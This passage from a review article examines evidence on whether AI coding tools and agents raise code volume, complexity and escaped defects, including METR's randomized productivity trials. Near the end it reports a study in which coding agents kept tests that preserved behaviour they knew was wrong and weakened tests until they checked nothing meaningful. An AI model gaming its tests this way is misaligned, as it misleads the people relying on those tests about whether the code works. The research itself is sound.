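| Follow-up fixes that somebody has checked | Public PRs and a person or model to read them | The fix may arrive before the faulty code is released |
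| Bugs traced with SZZ | A version history | The method often blames the wrong change |
| Lines changed by corrections | A version history and a classifier | One large repair can look like many bugs |
| Survival and churn | A version history | About three quarters of changes fix no defect |
| Static analysis warnings | A scanner | Most warnings are not bugs |

Even checked fixes can include defects that never reached users. Half of the repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, and a project that releases once a month could have made many of them before release. Comparing repair dates with release dates would help identify the defects that reached users. None of the measures below incidents accounts for severity, so a misaligned button counts as much as a fault that gives away money.

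Cost is becoming a weaker reason to rely on the remote measures. Rahman and colleagues paid about $47 to have three language models classify 5,303 commits, and Kondo and colleagues' agent traced bugs for about 17 cents each. Incident records are harder to get because companies seldom share them, and someone still has to work out which change caused each failure.

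## Whether the tools caused the decline

Suppose a company's incident records showed twice as many failures in the year after its teams adopted an AI coding tool. The tool might be responsible, but so might other changes at the company that year, and teams don't choose their tools at random.

### Rival explanations

The online shop's checkout team might have adopted an agent because it was behind schedule, and late teams cut corners with or without AI. It might have been starting a new product, which grows faster than an old one and has had less time to have its bugs fixed. Two experienced developers might have left in the same month. Or the company might have bought better monitoring along with the AI tool, and so recorded more incidents even if no more occurred.

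The table shows which study designs deal with each explanation.

| Rival explanation | Same team, before and after | Difference-in-differences with matched non-adopters | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry changed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teams under pressure adopt first | No, if the pressure is new | Only if earlier records show the pressure | Yes |
| Adopters have newer projects | No | Mostly, if the groups match on age and growth | Yes |
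| Staff left or joined at the same time | No | Only if the researchers measure it | Yes |
| The team records incidents better | No | Only if both groups record them alike | Not if the tool does the recording |

The last row is a problem even for a randomized trial. An agent that links every pull request to a ticket makes incidents easier to trace, so the teams with the agent would seem to cause more of them. Staffing changes can also be part of the agent's effect. If the shop dismissed two developers because it had the agent, researchers shouldn't adjust for their absence.

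Khosravani and Mockus's results show how little a before-and-after comparison can settle. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of the work after the project adopted Claude Code, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. Claude Code may have introduced bugs, made old bugs easier to fix, or labelled more of its work as fixes. Their count of commits that came just before a bug fix suggested the opposite trend.

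### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

A group led from Carnegie Mellon University tried to address several of these explanations at once. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that did not, following both groups from January 2024 to August 2025.

Cursor lets developers store instructions for the AI in a configuration file alongside the code. The researchers searched GitHub for these files and used the date of the first commit that touched one as the project's adoption date. This date is exact, but it shows only that somebody tried Cursor, so the results average over projects that used it every day and projects that dropped it within a week. Most adopting projects were small, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

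To find comparable projects, He, Miller and colleagues estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month. This estimate, called a propensity score, used the project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its longer history. For each adopter, they then looked for three non-adopters with a similar score and the same main programming language. The monthly history helps distinguish a growing project from one that is winding down, even if both had 20 pull requests in July.

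The match was acceptable but not close. Projects that adopted Cursor averaged 496 days old and 1,076 pull requests at the time of adoption, while the matched projects averaged 681 days and 266 pull requests. Because the adopters still tended to be newer and busier, the study could not rely on matching alone. Some non-adopters presumably used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI.

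### The parallel-trends assumption

Difference-in-differences relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool. Constant differences between the groups don't violate it, because the method compares how much each group changed.

Suppose adopters go from 200 warnings to 290 while matched non-adopters go from 200 to 220. The estimated effect is 90 − 20 = 70 extra warnings. But if the adopters were about to start a large rewrite that would have taken them to 260 anyway, the tool added only 30.

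He, Miller and colleagues used a method that predicts what each adopter would have looked like without Cursor:

expected outcome = the project's usual level + the general level that month + adjustments for measured changes

The model accounts for some staffing changes, because the changes it measures include the number of contributors and the size of the code. The researchers fitted it only to months in which a project had not adopted Cursor, and counted the difference between the actual and expected outcomes as the effect.

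Researchers can test the assumption indirectly by checking whether the groups' trends already differed before adoption. He, Miller and colleagues estimated the "effect" of Cursor two to six months before adoption, when it should have been zero. They skipped the month just before adoption because developers may have tried Cursor before committing a configuration file. None of the five outcomes showed a statistically significant difference in trend.

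This makes the assumption more believable, but the check cannot detect anything that begins in the same month as Cursor use. A developer who decides in March to rebuild an app's interface might install Cursor for that job. The project would look ordinary through February and then produce a great deal of new code, much of which the developer would have written without Cursor.

### A short burst of speed

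In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to about 14% in the second month, and after that neither measure was clearly above its expected level. Over the whole period after adoption, warnings were 30% higher than expected and cognitive complexity was 42% higher, and both increases persisted.

Some of that persistence follows from what the researchers measured. Lines added are counted from zero each month, but warnings and complexity are totals for all the code in a project. If a developer uses Cursor heavily in March and then stops, the warnings added in March will still be counted in August unless somebody removes them. The lasting increase is a burden on whoever maintains the project, but it doesn't mean Cursor kept making the code worse.

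The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration also made at least 80% of the commits, as we would expect if Cursor was responsible. They were smaller but still present when the researchers kept only months with at least ten commits, which makes it less likely that abandoned projects explain the pattern.

He, Miller and colleagues also tested whether accumulated problems slow down later work. A simple correlation can't show this, because writing code quickly creates problems and problems make it harder to write code. Another of their models predicts how many lines a project adds next month from its complexity or warnings this month, while allowing for its recent output, its size and its use of Cursor. The model uses only the part of this month's complexity that is predictable from values two or three months earlier. This separates cause from effect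 if those older values have no other influence on next month's output.

According to the model's coefficients, a project adds 39% fewer lines the next month when its complexity doubles (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61), and about 33% fewer when its warnings double. (The paper's text gives larger falls, of 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from its table.) By the same calculation, the 42% rise in complexity after adoption would cut later output by about 22%.

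That slowdown is noticeable but far too small to cancel a three- to fivefold gain within two months. Complexity would have to roughly quadruple to offset the whole boost from Cursor estimated in the model. He, Miller and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output was still higher in months when somebody edited Cursor's configuration, which fits this explanation. But people may also be more likely to edit configuration files in busy months.

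### One method finds no increase

The study's appendix repeats the analysis with two other methods for estimating the effect of adoption.

| Method | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcomes (the main method) | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Two-way fixed effects (an older method) | +82.7% | +18.5% | +26.0% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +53.6% | −10.5% (not significant) | −3.8% (not significant) |

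All three show that adopters wrote more code, but the third shows no increase in warnings or complexity. That result is the strongest reason to doubt the study's findings on quality, and articles that quote the 30% and 41% figures tend to leave it out.

He, Miller and colleagues suggest that the Callaway and Sant'Anna method lacked statistical power, because it analyses each month's adopters separately and many of those groups had fewer than 100 projects. Low power would explain a wide interval around a similar estimate, but the method's 95% intervals, calculated from the standard errors, exclude the main results. They run from about −30% to +14% for warnings and from about −23% to +20% for complexity.

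Another of the researchers' explanations seems more promising. The main method adjusts for changes after adoption, including growth in the size of the code, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses only information from before adoption. Adjusting for code size is questionable when the tool itself makes the code grow. The researchers say there is no consensus on when such adjustments help, so they advise caution about the quality results.

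In the study's further model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings after the researchers adjusted for code growth, although complexity was still 9% higher. They conclude that much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 30% increase from the main method, which was already supposed to adjust for code size.

### What the warnings were

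To explain the increase, He, Miller and colleagues sorted 195,010 warnings into 20 categories. These are some of the monthly averages for new warnings per project.

| Category | Before Cursor | After Cursor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 | A method name in the wrong style |
| Code hygiene | 6.6 | 22.7 | Code that somebody commented out and left behind |
| Code complexity | 7.6 | 22.9 | Deeply nested conditions |
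| Code style | 14.5 | 29.3 | An outdated way of writing a loop |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 | Code that can never run |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 | A password stored in the program |
| Concurrency | 5.0 | 3.1 | Two processes that interfere with each other |
| API usage | 17.8 | 13.4 | A call to a function that its makers have retired |

The first four categories account for about 60% of the net increase, while logic errors and security together account for less than 4%. A badly named method makes code harder for the next developer to work on, but it doesn't change how the software runs for customers. These figures therefore mainly suggest that the code became harder to maintain, and they are weak evidence about failures in production.

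Security warnings doubled from a low starting point, and one of them could matter more than a hundred naming complaints. But the breakdown comes from a convenience sample without a comparison group. The scanner may also have deleted resolved warnings from older versions, which would make the code look cleaner than it was in the months before Cursor adoption.

### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

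Three of the same researchers repeated the analysis for tools that open pull requests on their own (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*). They dated adoption from the first pull request by an agent such as Codex, Devin or Claude Code. Most projects adopted agents in spring or summer 2025. The researchers examined what happened when agents arrived in 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor and in 117 that already had one, but they did not compare agents with AI editors directly.

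| Estimated change after adoption | Cursor study | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

\* Not statistically significant.

The paper's summary figures of about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity are roughly the averages of the last two columns. The complexity results are close to those for Cursor, and the warning results are lower, so they don't suggest that agents leave more warnings than an AI editor does. The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it appears, because Agarwal and colleagues used the same main method and the same scanner. If adjusting for code size distorted the first study, it could have distorted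 the second in the same way.

The studies differ on how long the speed gains last. The gains from Cursor faded after two months, but projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent were still adding at least 49% more lines of code than expected after six months. Projects that already used an AI editor gained only briefly. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the first AI tool brings most of the benefit and later ones add little.

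The projects with an earlier AI editor were also much more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68 in the other group, and a large project with many reviewers may accept new code slowly whatever tools it has used before. By the sixth month, the projects with an earlier editor were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected. An agent seems unlikely to have reduced output that much. It is more likely that output in these projects and their matches would have followed different trends even without the agent.

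In the projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity was already significantly above expectation two months before the agents arrived, and Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. Comparable projects were also hard to find. The matching models used past activity to tell adopters from other projects, and they scored 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores that high mean that few non-adopters resembled the adopters, and the 117 projects had only 73 matches between them.

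*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also casts doubt on the idea that later tools add little. It follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers, with records of their AI use. The cumulative increase in commits was 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. The number of projects rose by only 50%. A study of existing projects could still find little gain from later tools if developers used some of the time they saved to start new projects, because it would miss that work.

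### Which causal claim survives

There is fairly good evidence that these tools made small open-source projects produce more code, at least for a while. The increase appears with all three methods in the Cursor study, and it was larger where agents were the first AI tool. The projects' code probably also became more complex, though this is less certain. The increase in warnings is weaker evidence of lower quality, because much of it may be due to the larger amount of code. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' reanalysis of the agent data, projects without instruction files already had elevated warnings before they adopted agents.

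Larger and older projects may fare better. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) applied a similar design to 74 established Java projects that adopted agents and 77 that did not. It counted architectural smells, structural problems such as two parts of a program that depend on each other. Over six months, the adopters' code grew 12.8% more than the comparison group's, while the number of smells barely changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82).

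Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, since nearly all of the drop came from the extra code. Their interval for the change in the number of smells runs from about −8% to +11%, so a modest increase is possible. The scanner also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, where structural problems would probably matter most.

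These results may not carry over to companies, which can require reviews and tests that a three-person open-source project does without. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes work by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who compared 24 organisations that used Cursor's agent with eight that did not. The adopters merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in reverts soon afterwards. With only eight organisations for comparison, a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected. At the company with the target of doubling output, He, Agarwal and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers, so they could not tell how the company would have done without AI.

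None of these studies recorded outages or other production incidents. They strengthen the evidence that AI adoption increases the amount of code, and more code could by itself produce more incidents of the kind Faros reported. Their data can't show whether a given amount of code now fails more often.

### What a better rollout would record

A company that plans to give agents to all its teams could answer much of this question at little extra cost by randomizing the order in which teams get them. If half the teams start in January and the rest in July, the later teams serve as a comparison group for six months, and neither pressure nor project age determines who goes first. A staggered rollout without randomization is still useful, but it again depends on the parallel-trends assumption.

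Companies can run experiments on AI coding tools. MIT Sloan describes research on the introduction of an AI coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, though that research measured productivity. Meta's records could also be used to compare teams with and without agents. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) linked reverts and production incidents to individual code changes, across more than 535,000 changes that an automated system had reviewed. Those changes had a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes, but the system was designed to pick out low-risk changes, so this doesn't show that automated review is safer.

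In Alenezi's simulations, a company needed about 50 teams to detect an effect on stability, and nearly 400 to test the amplifier view by checking whether strong teams suffer less than weak ones. These numbers assume a year of data without recording errors, so a real rollout would need more teams. Few companies have 400 comparable teams, so the amplifier view may remain untested until several companies pool their records.

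Silent faults should also be dated by when they were merged. If an early team merges one in May and somebody discovers it in August, when every team has agents, it should count against the tools the team was using in May. Somebody therefore has to trace each incident to the change that caused it, preferably without knowing which team had the agent.

A comparison with no AI at all is probably no longer possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that its trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. But companies can still randomize how much agents do alone, for example whether a person must read each change before it is merged. Most companies now face that decision anyway, since nearly everyone uses AI.

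## Whether checking AI output costs more time than it saves

In early 2025, when METR could still find enough developers willing to work without AI, it ran a randomized controlled trial on real open-source projects. Experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. If checking AI code takes longer than writing the code by hand, a busy team has a strong reason to check less, and more faults will probably reach users.

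### A coin flip for every task

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well, including scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main Haskell compiler. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

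Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other work that the project needed, mostly in tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task, which gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In the recordings that METR labelled, they used no AI on about one in six of these tasks. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. A developer who always knew when AI would help could not have lost time by having the option.

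The outcome was the developer's active time on a task, from understanding the problem to making the changes that a reviewer requested. Days spent waiting for a review did not count, and neither did the reviewer's own time. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this model:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

The estimate of e^β was 1.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The model includes each task's forecast to adjust for difficulty. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. A simple comparison of averages shows that they took 34% longer. Dividing out the difference in forecasts reduces this to about 22%, and the model reduces it to 19%.

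The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true value could be tiny or about twice the central estimate. A different calculation, which also accounts for chance in which developers took part, gave a somewhat wider interval. That wider interval may well include no effect, since the lower end of the first is already close to zero.

Developers reported their own times and knew which tasks allowed AI, which could have biased the result. But METR also had screen recordings, and for the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by video length and 24% by the developers' reports.

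### Why the tasks came first

Many studies of AI and productivity count commits, lines or pull requests, and AI can increase all of these without developers getting more done. For example, a developer who adds a discount box to an online shop by hand might open one pull request. With an AI tool, the same developer might open three, for the box, its tests and its documentation. The developer's measured output would triple, even though the shop gets the same feature.

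METR had developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so a task counted once however many pull requests it took. The coin flip also stopped developers from giving AI the easy tasks, which is a serious problem in comparisons of merged pull requests.

Developers could still do more than a task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, some of the measured slowdown was time spent on extra work. But the developers who thought AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

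Developers could also abandon tasks they didn't like. Seven tasks without AI and six with it went unfinished for lack of time, and developers dropped another 24 on purpose, most often because the work was too hard. Among developers who finished every task, the slowdown was 21%, so unfinished tasks don't seem to explain the result either.

### Where the time went

METR's staff and helpers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and used 84 of those hours, from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for output, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often, and one developer reported using Twitter while waiting for the AI.

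Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output would take about 11 of those 119 minutes (9%), and waiting about 5. This checking takes too little time to account for the whole 19-minute loss, especially as AI also saved some time on writing code. The 9% probably underestimates checking, though, because running the program to see whether the AI's code worked is also checking, and testing had its own label. METR also labelled shorter recordings first, so the shares may differ for long tasks.

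Much of the checking ended in rejection, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All the developers said they had to modify some of the AI code they used, 56% said they often made major changes to it, and three quarters said they read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and solved it by hand.

A simple model shows why the acceptance rate matters so much. Say a piece of code takes *W* minutes to write by hand, and prompting for it and checking the result take *C* minutes. With probability *p* the result is usable, and otherwise the developer writes the code by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

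*C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*,

which is less than *W* only if *C* is less than *p* × *W*. For code that takes 30 minutes by hand, a 44% chance of success means that prompting and checking have to take less than about 13 minutes. If the chance rises to 80%, they can take up to 24. The model leaves out the repairs that accepted code needed and anything a developer learned from a failed attempt. Still, it suggests that a moderate improvement in AI tools could turn a loss of time into a gain, even if developers check just as carefully.

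### One maintainer's weekends

One participant maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has over a million lines of code. The maintainer worked on 19 tasks over weekends in March and April 2025 and later published an account of them.

The maintainer used Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests, but it constantly broke the project's style conventions even though neighbouring folders were full of examples. After much rewording of the instructions, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then go so badly wrong that the maintainer had to start a new session. Another model kept adding a constant that does not exist in the web standard it was supposed to implement. One batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the expected hour, although the maintainer points out that forecasts were wrong in both directions, with and without AI.

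Without AI, the maintainer just started the recording and wrote code in a familiar project. Repetitive jobs were more fun with AI, because getting the agent to do everything was a bit like a game, but the maintainer doubted that it was any faster.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear about the other ten.

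| Likely cause | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI | They forecast a 24% saving and afterwards still believed in one of 20% |
| They knew their projects very well | They slowed down more on kinds of work they had often done before |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers described stray edits in unrelated parts of the code |
| AI output was unreliable | They accepted fewer than 44% of suggestions |
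| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project | One developer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay for the sake of older data, and the model had no way to know |

The first cause helps explain how an optional tool could slow people down, since developers who think AI saves them time will keep using it. The others help explain why earlier experiments found large time savings on small, self-contained exercises. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test each cause reliably, and say AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

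The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, which weakens the common objection that the developers were new to the tools. The one developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eventually help. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had actually had over 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including them brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero.

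### Faults that cost time instead of reaching users

METR did not measure escaped defects in the trial. It did not follow the merged changes into later releases or count the bugs that users found, yet people often cite the trial as evidence that AI makes software buggier.

The work also went through each project's normal review, which was strict. Becker and colleagues say that changes merged into these projects rarely contain mistakes, and every developer claimed to submit only high-quality PRs. So a faulty AI suggestion would mostly have slowed the developer down before the merge.

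The closest measure of quality is the time developers spent revising their work after a reviewer first looked at it, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. Reviewers may have found more to correct in the AI-assisted work, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers thought the PRs looked about equally good. The six-minute difference is also only 5% of a two-hour task, so most of the slowdown must have come before review.

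How long a task takes with AI depends on how much checking the project demands. The following numbers are invented.

| | Writing or prompting | Checking and fixing | Total | The double discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, strict project | 90 min | 30 min | 120 min | Fixed before the merge |
| With AI, strict project | 50 min | 90 min | 140 min | Fixed before the merge |
| With AI, hurried project | 50 min | 20 min | 70 min | Reaches customers |

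The AI tool produces the same first draft in both projects. Compared with careful work by hand, it appears to make the developer 17% slower in the strict project and 42% faster in the hurried one, where the team has to do the skipped work later. METR's result is therefore compatible with AI having no effect on escaped defects in strict projects and increasing them elsewhere. A large time saving at a company that reviews lightly can't be called a benefit until someone has also counted the defects.

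### The reviewer's time

METR's measure left out the people who reviewed the code, and agents can shift work onto them. Chen and Stratton studied this shift with records up to March 2026 from 718 firms that use Jellyfish's analytics. They used a difference-in-differences design based on when each firm adopted AI tools.

After firms adopted agents, their developers opened 23% more pull requests and added 30% more lines of code. Finished tasks rose only slightly, which could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer to check whether tasks had become bigger, and found no sign that they had.

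They attribute the gap to review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Developers saved time writing code, but some of that time apparently went into checking it, and other people did part of the checking. The extra checking was not necessarily wasted, since the figures on finished tasks do not separate sound work from work that later failed.

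### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomly chose which tasks allowed AI, but it cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reports separate estimates for the two groups.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
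|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither group's saving in the second trial is statistically significant. METR calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

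Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the six left in the trial take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, and the measured saving is 8%. Randomization cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

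Some tasks dropped out later because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If these developers gave up on the hardest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it is, which would also hide some of the time AI saves.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. If a developer gives the discount box to an agent, fixes an unrelated bug for 40 minutes while the agent works, and then checks the result for 20, the box could count as 20 minutes of work or 60. The first trial had less of this problem because most of its tasks date from February and March 2025, before developers commonly ran agents in the background. The distinction matters for companies because a team running several agents at once can merge many more PRs, as at the company with the target of doubling output,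 even if each task takes as long as before.

METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster. The returning developers' results give this some support. If the confidence intervals are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster has a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The missing tasks should have made the change look smaller than it was. But the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original sixteen.

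*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found a time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing from the data and that these resembled the ones that gained most from AI. TFD presents this as a rough exercise and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap. The saving could also be higher than 20%, since cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves far more than anything in the estimate.

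### What METR has tried since

METR has published several estimates in 2026, none of which replaces the original comparison. In February, METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because people also use agents for jobs they would not otherwise have done.

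A pilot in November dealt with the choice of tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

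That is a large improvement between two models, but there was no group without AI, so it does not show how much time either model saves. Progress on this task was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a program. Deciding whether a new discount box is safe to merge takes more judgement. METR's *Notes* cites other METR work which found that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests.

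Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at the AI company Anthropic gets done. The argument starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a strong assumption, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

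METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, or 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. This estimate concerns the models' abilities, which could improve twice as fast without any particular coding task taking half as long.

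### Felt speed and measured speed

The original 19% slowdown was measured with tools that few developers would choose now, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. For a task that would take an hour by hand, they believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 48 minutes, but the measured effect was an increase to about 71 minutes. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time. Before they saw the results, economists forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

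The developers were generally fairly good at judging time. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and their reported times agreed with the recordings. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they misjudged how long a task would have taken under the other condition, which they never experienced for that task. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

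Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, to 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Speed and value can differ because a developer may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, even though the dashboard is of little use.

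Looking back to March 2025, when many of the trial's tasks took place, the respondents gave a median estimate that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. This doesn't contradict the trial, because they were different people in different jobs, but the trial gives reason to doubt such estimates. METR examined seven people who gave especially high estimates of value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

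Survey evidence on reliability is weaker when respondents have to judge what would have happened without AI. DORA's respondents only had to estimate how often their changes had degraded the service. But technology leaders who say that AI code caused an outage are also judging whether it would have happened without that code. They can't observe that, just as METR's developers couldn't observe the same task done by hand.

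## What passes the checks and reaches production

A team that merges more code and checks it less carefully will ship more defects, even if the code is no worse than before. A simple formula separates the possible causes:

escaped defects = changes × defects per change × share missed by tests × share missed by review

Suppose the online shop's developers make 100 changes a month, averaging 0.3 defects each. If tests miss 40% of the defects and reviewers miss half of those that remain, then 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 defects a month reach customers. The team then adopts an agent and makes 180 changes a month. Its reviewers have less time for each change and miss 70% of the remaining defects, so about 15 defects a month reach customers.

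| Situation | Changes | Defects made | Caught by tests | Caught by reviewers | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| More changes, weaker review | 180 | 54 | 32.4 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| More changes, weaker review, better tests | 180 | 54 | 43.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| More changes, buggier code | 180 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

In the third row, the tests miss 20% of defects instead of 40%. Escaped defects fall to 7.6, fairly close to where the team started, although the reviewers still miss 70%. In the last row, the tests and reviewers are as good as they were before the agent, but each change contains 0.42 defects instead of 0.3.

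The second and last rows have the same number of changes and the same number of escaped defects, so counts of incidents and merged changes can't show whether the code got 40% buggier or the reviewers got worse at finding bugs. The rise in incidents per PR among Faros' customers could come from either cause.

The two rows differ in how many defects reviewers catch. That number rises from 6 to 6.5 if review has weakened, and from 6 to 15.1 if the code has got worse. A company could tell the two explanations apart by recording which review comments led to a bug fix before the merge, rather than to a style change such as a renamed variable.

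Incident counts also depend on how many escaped defects people notice. Alenezi's simulation assumes that 30% of escaped defects break something immediately and a quarter of the rest surface later as bugs that users run into, which leaves just over half that never surface. The actual shares depend on the company, and a change in monitoring could alter a company's incident count without any change in the code.

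### When tests and reviewers miss the same defects

The last share in the formula should cover only defects that have already got past the tests. A team that uses the share of all defects its reviewers miss is assuming that tests and reviewers miss defects independently. If tests miss 40% and reviewers miss 50%, then 20% of defects get through under that assumption. If reviewers missed everything the tests missed, 40% would get through, and the shop would start with 12 escaped defects a month instead of 6.

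Some overlap is normal because subtle faults are hard for anyone to find. The overlap is probably larger when one model writes both the code and the tests, since a misreading of the task can end up in both. Suppose a third of the agent's defects come from such misreadings, and its tests catch none of these and miss the usual 40% of the rest. The tests then miss 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 60% of the agent's defects, and the number of escaped defects in the second row rises from 15 to about 23.

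*Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) makes the same argument about tests that repeat an agent's assumptions, but it is a proposal without measurements. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) gives some evidence from agents at work. Some agents wrote tests that preserved behaviour they had recognised as wrong, and some weakened a test until it no longer checked what it was supposed to. In 55.7% of the runs, the agent made no attempt to measure which parts of the code its tests had exercised, so it could see that the tests passed but not how much code was untested.

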